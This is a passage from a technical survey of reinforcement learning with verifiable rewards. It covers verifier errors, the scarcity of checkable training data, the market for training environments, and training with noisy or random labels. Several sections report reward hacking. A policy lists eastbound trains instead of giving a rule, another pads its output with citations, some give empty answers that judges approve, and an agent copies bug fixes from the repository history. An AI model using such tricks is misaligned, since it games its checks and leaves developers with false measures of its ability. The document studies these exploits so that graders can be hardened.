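The policy did not learn to exploit the weak tests either. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) calls the proportion of accepted responses that are wrong the "hacked share". The extra tests put this share at 14.5% in the first quarter of Zhang's training and 15.2% in the last. It did not grow in two other small models, even when training lasted 800 steps, although the test could have missed a modest rise in one of them. Untrained models already wrote many of the same wrong programs, so the weak tests rewarded existing mistakes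 without training the policy to make more.

Zhang also reviewed all 2,821 programs counted as wrongly accepted in the main experiment and found that only about half were definitely wrong. Many of the others had failed because the extra tests rejected correct code, used inputs the task did not allow, or ran out of time. Adding tests to remove false positives can therefore create false negatives. Gupta and Joshi report a worse case, in which 61.9% of the repair tests written by language models rejected a known-correct solution.

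Developers can find the worst tests with little compute. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count predicted well which tasks would later reward wrong code, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Just 18 of the 250 tasks accounted for about half of the wrongly rewarded programs. Repairing the tests for those tasks would mainly make the reward more trustworthy, since even replacing every test hardly improved the model.

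### Lists in place of rules

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied a checker that policies learned to exploit. Each problem describes several trains and which ones go east. The policy must find a rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". Many rules can be correct, so the checker applies the proposed rule to the given trains and tests whether the directions match. A response that just lists the eastbound trains also passes, even though it contains no rule.

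Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with this checker and the other with a stricter one that first renamed the trains and cars. A real rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names does not. They scored both copies with both checkers, on a scale up to 10. For the copy trained with the original checker, the two scores rose together until about step 250, when the stricter score levelled off and the other kept rising. The gap reached about 3.5 points, but it stayed near zero for the copy trained with the stricter checker.

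Some released models show the same behaviour. On 1,000 of these problems, GPT-5-nano gave 368 answers that passed only the weaker check, and GPT-5 gave four. Olmo-3-32B gave none, but Olmo-3.1-32B, which was trained for longer with reinforcement learning in the same set-up, gave 13. Several models without RLVR also gave none. Helff and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is specific to models trained with RLVR. The released models alone are weak evidence for this, since two of the RLVR-trained models never used the shortcut and the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. The controlled runs are better evidence, though there was only one run per checker.

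The contrast with Zhang's result probably comes from how widely each trick applies. A buggy program that passes the tests for one Python task is of no use on the next, so the policy has no general habit to learn. Listing the trains works on every problem, and on hard problems it is easier than finding a rule. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) raises the related question of whether policies mostly inherit their false positives from the original model or training amplifies them. Researchers disagree, and the answer may depend on the fact that all problems share the same parameters, so an update on one problem can spread a trick to the others.

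Padding is another trick that works across problems. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a policy learned to pad its explanations with citations because the checker accepted them too readily. In every replication, the true reward was lower than with training on an exact reward. According to Gupta and Joshi, policies trained against language-model judges can also learn to give empty responses that the judges approve.

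A structural check like renaming the trains removes only the exploit it was designed for. A response that listed each eastbound train's full description instead of its name could still pass. The method also requires a change to the problem that preserves every genuine solution and makes the fake ones fail, and for many tasks there is no such change.

### Using a trusted checker some of the time

Developers who cannot repair a flawed checker may still have a reliable one that is too expensive to use on every response. Egashira and colleagues tested replacing the flawed checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. For flaws that had caused a plateau, using the perfect checker on one step in ten was enough that training was only delayed. For the "python" flaw, one step in ten only slowed the collapse, and preventing it took the perfect checker on every second step, which saves much less.

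In most cases the policy kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic, which satisfied both checkers. The flawed checker then accepted every response and caused no updates, so all further learning came from the steps that used the perfect checker. The flawed checker's reward also became useless for measuring progress.

Egashira and colleagues found the same delays, plateaus and collapses with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a model with 32 billion parameters, but they tested only decimal sums and flaws they had added themselves. Zhang's policies had at most 1.5 billion parameters and wrote short programs. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, few go beyond 32 billion parameters, and most are about mathematics. Only seven test a defence against exploitable errors during training, each on one task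 or a few models. A larger policy might find exploits that these small ones missed, or it might solve enough problems correctly that exploits would add less to its reward.

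## Why is high-quality verifiable reasoning data scarce?

High-quality verifiable data is scarce because a training problem has to meet several conditions at once, and some of them conflict. Problems with thoroughly checked answers are often too easy or already familiar to the model, and experts need a long time to write and check problems hard enough to be worth training on. The supply of useful problems also shrinks as the model improves, because it learns nothing more from a problem it solves every time.

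### What a usable problem needs

A usable problem needs a clear question, a correct reference answer, an answer that a checker can read, and a suitable difficulty. It also must not have appeared in the model's training data. "Add up the primes below 20" meets the first three conditions but is too easy, because a strong model would get it right on every attempt.

Much text from the web is unclear on its own. A reader can't answer "Find the area of the shaded region" without the figure, or "repeat the calculation for the second case" without seeing the first. In *Webscale-RL*, Cen, Chen and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn web pages and other documents into questions with short answers. They first discarded pages that were mostly menus and footers, and fragments that lacked the context to verify an answer. They later removed questions that gave away their answers.

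A clear question may still lack a trustworthy answer. *Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026) describes about 600,000 questions and answers from Art of Problem Solving, a forum for competition mathematics. Members wrote the solutions, which vary in format and are sometimes incomplete. Tests for programming problems are also hard to supply. To build rStar-Coder, a set of programming problems, researchers started from 37,700 problems by human experts and used a model to generate 1,656,000 new ones. Their procedure for producing tests succeeded on only 380,000 of these, or 23%.

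The right difficulty for a problem depends on the model. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people for the research group Epoch AI about the tasks that AI companies use in reinforcement learning. Several wanted a model to succeed on at least 2% to 3% of its attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, a group of eight attempts has a 15% chance of containing a success, and a group of 64 has a 73% chance. Developers can therefore use harder problems if the model makes more attempts at each one.

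A model that met a problem in pretraining may recall the answer, in which case the reward reinforces memory rather than reasoning. Developers can compare their training problems with public benchmarks, as Cen and colleagues did, to keep test questions out of training. Comparing them with the pretraining data is harder, because the developers of many open models do not publish it. Excluding problems the model has already seen probably removes some of the most trustworthy ones. An old olympiad problem, for example, has circulated widely, so many people have checked its answer, but it also appears on many web pages.

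These losses add up quickly. Yeo and colleagues, for example, lost about three-quarters of their web prompts in filtering.

### Answers too long to match

The need for a checkable answer excludes whole kinds of reasoning. The irrationality of the square root of 2 has many valid proofs, and a rule that compares text cannot determine whether a new one is valid. A proof also has no final value to extract, because the question already states the conclusion. Diagnoses are also hard to check, because a good one weighs several explanations and two doctors may word the same conclusion differently.

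According to Lu and colleagues, developers typically discard problems whose answers are hard to verify. One of their examples is MegaScience, a dataset of 650,000 questions and answers from nearly 12,000 university textbooks. Many of its medicine and economics questions call for several paragraphs of discussion, and many of its chemistry answers contain specialised formulas that are hard to check by rule.

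A proof checker such as Lean can verify a proof whatever its wording, but someone first has to translate the problem into formal language, and the checker certifies only the translated statement. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal benchmarks that reported 4,833 defects, 398 of them mechanically proved. Some statements were so weak that proving them established nothing, and others were impossible to prove. Automatic translation also makes mistakes. In one system that translated answers before proving them, about 15% of the accepted answers were wrong.

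Developers can instead rewrite the problem, for example by changing "Prove that this expression never exceeds 4" to "What is the largest value of this expression?" A program can check the new answer, but the policy may find it by trying a few values, without proving it.

True-or-false questions make guessing even easier. In the earlier example of Wen and colleagues' argument, flawed chains reached the right answer 20% of the time, and the average advantages of sound and flawed chains differed by 1.42. If guessing leads flawed chains to the right answer half the time, the difference falls to 0.82, so the reward favours sound reasoning less strongly.

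### What the open datasets contain

The larger open datasets mostly rely on language models to write the questions, the answers or both. The table below gives their approximate sizes. *CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used AI coding agents to build one of the datasets listed, which is for agents that operate ordinary software through its screen.

| Dataset | Problems | Source | Way of checking |
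|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, training set | 7,500 | Mathematics competitions | Reference answer |
| DeepScaleR | 40,000 | Competitions and other mathematics datasets | Reference answer |
| ProRL mixture | 136,000 | Existing datasets in mathematics, code, science and other areas | Rules or tests |
| OpenR1-Math | 220,000 | Mathematics problems, with solutions from DeepSeek-R1 | Reference answer |
| rStar-Coder, generated part | 380,000 | A model's variations on expert-written problems | Tests |
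| GooseReason | Over 700,000 | Forum solutions, textbooks and code, turned into multiple-choice questions | Correct option |
| Webscale-RL | 1.2 million | Questions that a model drew from web pages and other documents | Short reference answer |
| Nemotron | 3.9 million | Mathematics, code and science, with answers from several models | Varies |
| CUA-Gym | 32,112 | Tasks in 110 software environments, built by AI agents | A reward program for each task |

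Two other widely used mathematics sets, DAPO-Math-17K and DeepMath-103K, have their approximate sizes in their names.

Cen and colleagues rate DeepScaleR as hard to enlarge because it draws on competitions and human annotation. Datasets with answers from a stronger model are easier to enlarge, but their quality depends on that model. Nemotron's size overstates how much data is available for RLVR, because the dataset is also used for supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't need checkable answers.

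Cen and colleagues compare fewer than 10 billion tokens of reinforcement learning data with more than a trillion tokens of pretraining data. This exaggerates the shortage, because in RLVR the policy generates most of the text it learns from. A better comparison is between the number of problems in a dataset and the number a long run uses. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step, a total of 332,800 questions. A run of that length would use each training problem in MATH about 44 times and each problem in DeepScaleR about eight times.

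The shortage is worse outside mathematics and programming. Lu and colleagues found no open RLVR data for cybersecurity. When they continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the ProRL mixture, its average science score rose by only 0.13 points, which they attribute to the lack of science problems.

### How often the reference answers are wrong

Even small collections made by people can contain many errors. HumanEval is a set of 164 hand-written Python problems for testing language models. Gupta and Joshi report that 11% of its reference solutions (about 18) are wrong. Its tests were also too weak. When researchers expanded them 80-fold, models' measured success rates fell by up to 29%.

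PRM800K is a collection of human judgements on the individual steps of mathematical solutions, and about 20% of these labels are wrong. Researchers use them to train process reward models, not as answer keys, so the error rate is weak evidence about errors in final answers. But it shows how often human annotators misjudge mathematical reasoning.

A reference answer can also be correct but incomplete. To build a set of false labels, one study that Gupta and Joshi cite collected answers that a model had apparently got wrong. Of these, 16.4% were actually correct and had been marked wrong because the reference answer was incomplete or the comparison had failed. The study also found annotation errors in most of a sample of database-query problems.

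A dataset can still have flaws after people have screened it. Human reviewers screened the software-repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on AI data companies, describes how OpenAI stopped using the set after a check of 138 tasks found substantial flaws in 59.4% of them. The rate for the whole set is probably lower, because OpenAI checked only tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over repeated runs.

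### What checking costs

The surest way to confirm a reference answer is to have a second expert solve the problem without seeing that answer. If the two answers differ, someone has to work out which is right. This at least doubles the work, which takes longest on the hard problems needed to train strong models.

Language models can do some of the checking, but they help least on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that worked without reference answers and rejected only 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter of problems, but 49.0% for the hardest quarter. Asking several models to vote helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In another study, nine leading models acting as judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

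Tasks that involve software take longer still. Wang and colleagues estimate that an expert needs hours to write one by hand, because the instruction, the starting state of the software, and the program that assigns the reward must all fit together. If the task is to move all of last month's invoices into a new folder, for example, the software must already contain such invoices, and the reward program must accept a correct result however the agent reached it.

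Barber and Denain's interviewees said a task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. Especially complex software engineering tasks can cost $20,000, but rarely do. At the usual prices, 7,500 tasks, the number of training problems in MATH, would cost between $1.5 million and $15 million. About 40,000 tasks, the number in DeepScaleR, would cost between $8 million and $80 million. Ordinary mathematics problems should cost less, because they need no software around them.

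Labour probably makes up most of the price. Mercor, one of the largest suppliers, recruits doctors, lawyers, researchers and other specialists to write and assess training material. It pays these contractors about two-thirds of its revenue, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a summary of reporting by The Information.

Training on a bad problem also wastes computing power. Barber and Denain quote an estimate that each task uses about $2,400 of compute during training, so a flawed task bought for $200 would waste 12 times its price. The estimate comes from Mechanize, which sells training environments and so has an interest in persuading customers to pay for quality, but the argument holds even if the true figure is much lower.

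### Problems wear out

A stronger model needs harder problems, so a dataset becomes less useful as the models trained on it improve. Lu and colleagues measured this for ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model that had already trained for more than 20,000 GPU-hours. Only about 25% of the 136,000 problems in its training mixture still produced both correct and wrong responses. GRPO could no longer learn from the rest, and further training on the same mixture brought almost no improvement.

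With the same training recipe, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B improved for more than 2,000 steps, while the stronger Qwen-4B-Instruct ran out of useful training problems sooner and levelled off or got worse after 300. Size may not fully explain the difference, because Qwen's earlier training could have included similar problems.

When a model fails a problem on every attempt, sometimes the problem is too hard, and sometimes its reference answer is wrong or its tests are flawed. The reward is the same in either case. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees would keep a problem the model never solved only if another annotator had solved it independently.

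These faulty problems also become a larger share of the problems that the model does not yet reliably get rewarded for. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 problems, and 5% have wrong reference answers. Once the model always solves 80% of the sound problems, 19,000 sound ones remain. All 5,000 faulty ones also remain, because a model that solves them correctly gets no reward. The faulty problems now make up 21% of the remainder, so checking becomes more important as the model improves.

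Companies may retire problems well before they are useless. One interviewee suggested starting with a mixture of problems that the model solves 0%, 5% and 30% of the time. Some of those at 0% become learnable as training goes on, and those that reach about 70% can be replaced with harder ones. At 70%, a group of eight attempts still has a 94% chance of containing both successes and failures, so the problem could still contribute to training. Replacing it with a harder one is presumably a better use of the compute.

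Replacing the retired problems takes people who can solve harder ones. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) say in *DE-Venus* that the shortage of reference answers is worse in specialised fields where expertise is scarce. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees, the founder of an environment company, disagreed about the cause, saying that finding experts is not that hard but managing them and controlling quality is. Both could be right, since far more people can judge an expense report than can confirm a new result in algebraic geometry.

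The shortage may now matter more outside mathematics. The interviewees described mathematics tasks as relatively easy to produce, and one thought demand for them might be shrinking. Another said these tasks do not improve other abilities as much. Yeo and colleagues focused on mathematical problems with human-checked answers, but AI companies now also need tasks from a much wider range of work.

### The market for training environments

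A training environment consists of the software in which a model attempts tasks and the actions the model can take there. For example, the software might be a copy of a spreadsheet program, and one task might be to build a table of revenue by region, which a grader would compare with a reference solution. Many mathematics problems need no environment, because the model only has to write an answer.

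Companies build copies of websites for training because real sites are poorly suited to it. Wang and colleagues point out that real sites require logins, limit the number of requests, and cannot be reset to the same state for each attempt. A simple copy costs about $20,000, but one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. One copy can support hundreds of tasks, which lowers the cost per task.

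New environments seem to help agents more than additional tasks in existing ones. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of environments from 10 to 80, their agents improved in ways that more data from the same environments could not match.

Estimates of total spending vary widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC, an investor, estimates in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* that Anthropic spends tens of millions of dollars a year with coding and computer-use vendors, and expects AI companies' spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Both figures for Anthropic could be accurate, since the first is a plan under discussion and the second is an estimate of existing contracts. Even $1 billion would be small compared with the roughly $19 billion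 that OpenAI was projected to spend on compute for research and development in 2026.

Figures published in the second half of 2026 show a large market, but they cover more than environments. 茄子 reports that Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of the year, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models. Part of that money paid for assessing models' answers. The six largest Chinese AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, which gives no separate figure for environments.

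In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a company that had recreated hundreds of business applications for training. Riley (2026), in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*, quotes Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, as saying that the "constraint has shifted to the environments themselves", though Foody has a commercial interest in that claim.

One result from Mercor suggests that a modest number of expert tasks can improve a large model. The company trained Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open model, on 1,928 tasks created by specialists, according to EconoTimes's description of a company guide. The model's success rate on 480 separate tasks rose from 16.1% to 27.3%. At the usual prices, the training tasks would have cost between about $0.4 million and $3.9 million. However, the result comes from the company selling the tasks, and the model still failed nearly three-quarters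 of the test.

Barber and Denain's interviewees said the main bottleneck was maintaining quality while increasing production. One researcher complained that many companies use AI to produce buggy copies of websites that are useless for training. Another worried about how to keep contractors from using language models to do their work. A reference answer supplied by a model may repeat the mistakes that an expert was supposed to catch.

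It is hard to stop contractors from using AI to do their work. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed contractors who assess ChatGPT's responses. Companies had dismissed several for using AI, but reviewers were instructed not to use automatic AI detectors because they were unreliable. Reviewers had to look for signs such as repetitive wording and unusually fast work. One contractor who had worked for various AI companies admitted to sometimes choosing the worst response on purpose. These people rated responses and did not write checkable problems, but buyers of such problems depend on the same kind of workforce.

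Reward hacking was the interviewees' most consistent concern. In a software-repair task, the project's history may include the later change that fixed the bug. A model that can open that history can copy the fix and pass the tests without diagnosing anything. The same trick works on every task that leaves the history accessible, so a policy can learn it as a general habit, much as the policies of Helff and colleagues learned to list trains. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to make a grader robust against such tricks.

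Some buyers now test data before they commit to it. 硅星人 reports that Chinese AI companies calculate the return on their purchases and run ablations, training with and without a supplier's data to see whether it helps. They blacklist suppliers whose data is disorderly. The report also mentions claims that experts have lent their names to synthetic data. Investors are still eager to enter the business. In September 2026, UniPat, a Chinese data company less than a year old, was reportedly discussing an investment of about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion.

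## Does training need many correct answer labels?

Training needs few correct labels to bring out skills that a model already has, and for some models it needs almost none. It needs many more to improve a model that lacks those skills, or to get the full benefit of training. Most of the evidence that correct labels hardly matter comes from Qwen models on mathematics, and much of it does not hold for other models.

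### One problem, more than a million attempts

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem. In the problem, the pressure of wind on a sail varies with the sail's area and the cube of the wind's speed, and the model has to use one set of measurements to find the wind speed for a different area and pressure. They copied the problem 128 times to fill each batch and sampled eight responses per copy, so each step included 1,024 attempts.

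Training on the sail problem alone raised the model's best score on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 74.0%. Training on 1,209 problems, including this one, raised it to 75.2%. Training on a single geometry problem instead raised the average over six mathematics benchmarks from 17.6% to 35.7%, compared with 35.9% for all 1,209 problems.

Many other problems worked nearly as well. Of the 14 that Wang and colleagues tried one at a time, 12 raised the best MATH-500 score by 28 to 38 points. The other two, one with a wrong label and one that was too hard for the model, still raised it by 18 and 9 points.

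The model could hardly have learned much mathematics from the sail problem, because before training it already gave the correct answer, 12.7, in 57.8% of 128 attempts. A large part of the improvement came from better formatting. In one example, the untrained model responded to a test equation by repeating a single word and never gave an answer. Wang and colleagues found that better formatting also accounts for much of the gain from training on the full set of problems.

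"Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example" trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single labelled problem and raised its MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 73.6%, a gain of about 38 points. The paper also tested training with no reward, using only an entropy bonus, which encourages varied token choices. After 20 steps the model scored 63.4%, so about 27 of the 38 points needed no label.

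The remaining points do seem to depend on the label. The dataset's answer to the sail problem is 12.8, which is slightly wrong, since the cube root of 2,048 is 12.699. Wang and colleagues repeated the training with other labels and recorded the best score each run reached:

| Label for the sail problem | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| 12.8, the dataset's answer | 74.8% |
| 12.7, the correct answer | 73.4% |
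| 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes gives | 57.0% |
| 929725, a wrong answer that the model never gives | 64.4% |
| None, with only the entropy bonus | 63.4% |

A small error in the label did no harm. With an absurd label, no response ever earned the reward, so the model performed about as well as it did when trained with the entropy bonus alone. A wrong label that the model could produce as an answer was worse than an absurd one, because the model learned to give that answer.

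Within 100 steps, the model was solving the sail problem almost every time, but its average benchmark score rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. The entropy bonus seems responsible, since without it scores improved little after step 150. After about 1,400 steps, the model's reasoning on the sail problem turned into multilingual gibberish mixed with the correct calculation, though its responses to test problems stayed readable.

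The result is less impressive on other models. The average score of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 17.5% to 19.0% after training on one problem and to 19.8% after training on 1,209. One problem did nearly as well as 1,209 here, mainly because the larger set improved the score so little. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to write long chains of thought, one problem added 6.9 points and 16 problems added 10.5. Extra problems may matter more once a model no longer needs help with format.

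*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) extends the result to other subjects. Training on one well-chosen mathematics problem improved a model's scores in physics, chemistry and biology, and training on an artificial problem that combined several subjects improved them more. A mathematics problem contains no chemistry, so the model must already have known the chemistry it used.

### Rewards that ignore the correct answer

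Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, kept the problems but replaced the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500 at the start, on problems from DeepScaleR:

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The untrained model's most common answer, right or wrong | 27.1 points |
| The untrained model's most common answer, only on problems where it was labelled wrong | 24.1 points |
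| Nothing in the response: each one had a 50% chance | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 points |

The random reward is the most surprising case. It is equally likely to reward correct and wrong responses, so its Youden's index is zero, and the theory of random errors predicts no progress on average.

These gains carried over poorly to other model families. OLMo2 models improved substantially only with correct rewards. Llama models mostly stayed level or got worse when rewarded at random or for wrong answers. Shao and colleagues also repeated the one-problem training on ten models, but it often brought no gain outside the Qwen family. They advise researchers to test new kinds of reward on several families, since almost any reward appears to work on Qwen.

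A low starting score may also exaggerate the gains. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if training improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the untrained model given a few worked examples in its prompt, since adding examples requires no training. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B is very sensitive to its prompt, and that even an irrelevant one can raise its initial score considerably. Changing the prompt may therefore produce some of the 21-point gain without any training.

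### Why random rewards can help

One explanation is that GRPO's clipping strengthens behaviours the model already has. Shao and colleagues did not settle on a mechanism in the first version of their paper, but adopted this explanation in their February 2026 revision.

A random reward raises each token's probability as often as it lowers it, so the changes should cancel out. Clipping upsets this balance when training makes several updates from one batch. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token that starts at 90% has an upper bound of 108%, so clipping never limits its rise. If its probability falls below 72%, clipping blocks further decreases but allows increases, and the probability recovers. A token that starts at 10% has bounds of 8% and 12%, and the same process returns it to that range from either side. Over many rounds, likely tokens tend to become more likely.

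One habit that grew in this way was writing Python code as part of the reasoning, without running it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its responses before training and in more than 90% afterwards, even with random rewards. Its responses were correct 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote the study, writes in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that much of what RLVR does here is help the model use code more often.

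Based on the study's figures, more frequent use of code seems to explain less than half of the 21-point gain. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, raising the share of responses that use code from 65% to 90% would have raised the overall score from 49.4% to 57.6%, or about 8 points. This estimate is rough because the model may use code on easier problems, but other changes must account for a good part of the gain.

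Another explanation is that Qwen had memorised the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) showed this with a completion test, which checks whether a model can complete a benchmark problem from its first part. If the model reproduces the missing text, it has almost certainly seen the problem before. Random rewards could then raise the score by making the model more likely to recall answers, without improving its reasoning.

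Shao and colleagues' results on newer problems support this explanation. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points and correct ones by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the developers had collected the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Small differences mean little because each competition has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points.

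*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the memorised answers inside the network and identifies layers that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall. However, it treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. Ordinary learning would produce the same change, so the method assumes part of what the paper sets out to show.

The last explanation is the model's general strength. To reduce the role of memorisation, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training data absent from the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. It found that clipped updates with random rewards mainly change the policy's entropy. If such training makes a model give its most common answer more often, the model's score will rise when that answer is usually right and fall when it is usually wrong. This would explain why Shao and colleagues found that smaller models benefited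 less. The gains would also be limited, because such training could not correct the most common answer where it is wrong.

The three explanations are compatible. Clipping explains how an uninformative reward can move the policy in a consistent direction, and memorisation and general strength explain why that movement raises the score. Under any of the three, a 21-point gain from random rewards is weak evidence that a model can learn new mathematics without correct labels.

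### When the wrong labels are really wrong

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, make the strongest case for correct labels. They first checked a sample of 20 supposedly wrong labels that Shao and colleagues had used, and found that eight were correct. These had been mistaken for wrong labels because the reference answers were incomplete or the comparisons failed.

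To clean the set, they had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, then used a rule-based checker and a language model to find labels that matched a valid answer. They removed these labels, which made up 16.4% of the set, leaving 12,769 wrong ones. They inspected 100 of the final verdicts by hand and found no errors.

The original set therefore contained about 2,500 correct labels. These were a minority, but they were about twice as many as the 1,209 problems that had been enough for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, so they could plausibly have contributed to the gains.

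Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for about 600 steps. Compared with a model trained on clean data, the model trained only on wrong labels scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 points lower on AIME and 8.5 points lower on AMC, another mathematics competition. It did no better than a model rewarded for any boxed answer. The gap grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

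Wrong labels also narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. It still did better than the untrained model on a single attempt, but its pass@$k$ was up to 6.1 points lower with more attempts. Training on clean labels raised pass@$k$ throughout. Responses became shorter too, from 1,343 tokens to 932 on AIME when all the labels were wrong.

The likely reason is that these labels were the model's own common mistakes. Its average reward was 149% higher on the wrong labels than on clean ones, because it produced the wrong answers more readily. Training made it more confident in those answers, and it explored less.

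Zhu and Kang conclude that the earlier findings of robustness are invalid. This goes too far for random rewards, which are assigned by chance without using labels, so they cannot benefit from correct labels mixed in with wrong ones. Zhu and Kang's own test of randomness instead assigned each problem a random whole number from 1 to 1,000 as its answer. Nearly every response failed, and the model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting level. Occasional lucky matches may have caused this drop, because GRPO gives a very large advantage to a response that is the only one in its group to earn the reward, so training would strongly reinforce whatever led to the guess.

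Changing the algorithm did not make up for bad labels. Zhu and Kang trained on data with 50% wrong labels using five alternatives to GRPO, including *DAPO* and the forward correction of Cai and colleagues, which was given the true error rate. All five finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with clean labels, and none was consistently better than GRPO with the same noise. These methods change how strongly the policy responds to a reward or which groups it uses, but they cannot identify which labels are wrong.

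The most practical evidence comes from human errors in BIRD, a dataset of questions that a model has to turn into database queries. Zhu and Kang took 600 of its training problems and had one researcher propose corrections and another check them. Of these problems, 372 (62%) needed fixing. Zhu and Kang then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on both versions. Accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected version than on the original.

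These models came from several families, including Llama and DeepSeek, and the researchers tested them on a benchmark with corrected answers. Fixing 372 problems also takes much less work than writing thousands of new ones. But 62% is an unusually high error rate, so correcting a better dataset would probably help less.

### A wrong label matters if the policy can produce it

In RLVR, a label has an effect only when some response matches it, whereas in image classification a wrong label always pulls the model towards the wrong category. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong label active if the policy can produce it and inactive otherwise.

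The effect of a wrong label depends on how often the policy gives the same wrong answer. If it does so 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight responses contain no match and cause no update, so the problem is mostly wasted. At 30%, 94% of groups contain a match, and training steadily reinforces the mistake.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems. For inactive noise, they replaced correct labels with text that the model was unlikely to write. For active noise, they replaced them during training with wrong answers that the model had just given. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, on which the untrained model scored 24.8%:

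| Share of wrong labels | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

With 90% inactive noise, only 80 labels were correct, yet the model still gained more than 11 points. With 90% active noise, it finished below its starting score. The sail problem showed the same difference on a small scale, as the answer 4, which the model could reach, did more harm than 929725, which it could not.

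In the inactive column, going from 80 to 400 correct labels made no difference, but going from 400 to 720 added 8.4 points. A few labels were enough for the first gains, but further gains required many more. These results come from one model and a small dataset, and part of the decline could reflect the rollouts wasted on unusable problems.

Correct labels can partly protect the model from wrong ones, because all problems share the same parameters. Learning to solve one problem properly can make the right answer likelier on another, even if that other problem has a wrong label. Yang and colleagues express the balance as

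$$\Delta = \gamma\,(1-\rho)\,G_c - \rho\,G_n$$

where $\rho$ is the share of wrong labels, $G_c$ and $G_n$ are the average sizes of the advantages on problems with correct and wrong labels, and $\gamma$ measures how much progress on one problem carries over to another. While $\Delta$ is positive, correct answers gain on the wrong labels. If $G_c$ and $G_n$ are equal and $\gamma$ is 0.5, the turning point is one wrong label in three. The argument assumes that the correct answer starts out more likely than the wrong label, which is false for the labels that Zhu and Kang used, since those were the model's most common answers.

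In a run with 50% wrong labels, the model's most common answer at first became correct more often on both correctly and wrongly labelled problems. The wrongly labelled problems fell behind only later. Yang and colleagues use that early period to repair the labels. If the most common answer to a problem stays the same and becomes more frequent over several passes, it replaces the label. With half of the labels wrong, this raised the average score from 36.1% to 44.9% for inactive noise and from 35.5% to 41.9% for active noise.

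This result is consistent with Zhu and Kang's failure to find a remedy, because the methods they tried left the labels unchanged, while this one replaces individual labels that look wrong. With 90% active noise, repair brought the model back only to 25.1%, about where it had started, because too few correct labels remained for it to learn better answers.

### Why Qwen tolerates what Llama does not

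In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) varied the number of problems and the share of wrong labels, and compared Qwen with Llama. They trained on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, using between 8 and 2,048 problems. To exclude problems that were too hard or too easy for the model, they kept only those it solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts.

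A training run saturates, in their terms, when its average reward first reaches 99% of the highest value in the run. These are the results with eight problems:

| Training problems | Model | Steps to saturation | Gain by then, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 on MATH-500 |
| Mathematics | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 on MATH-500 |
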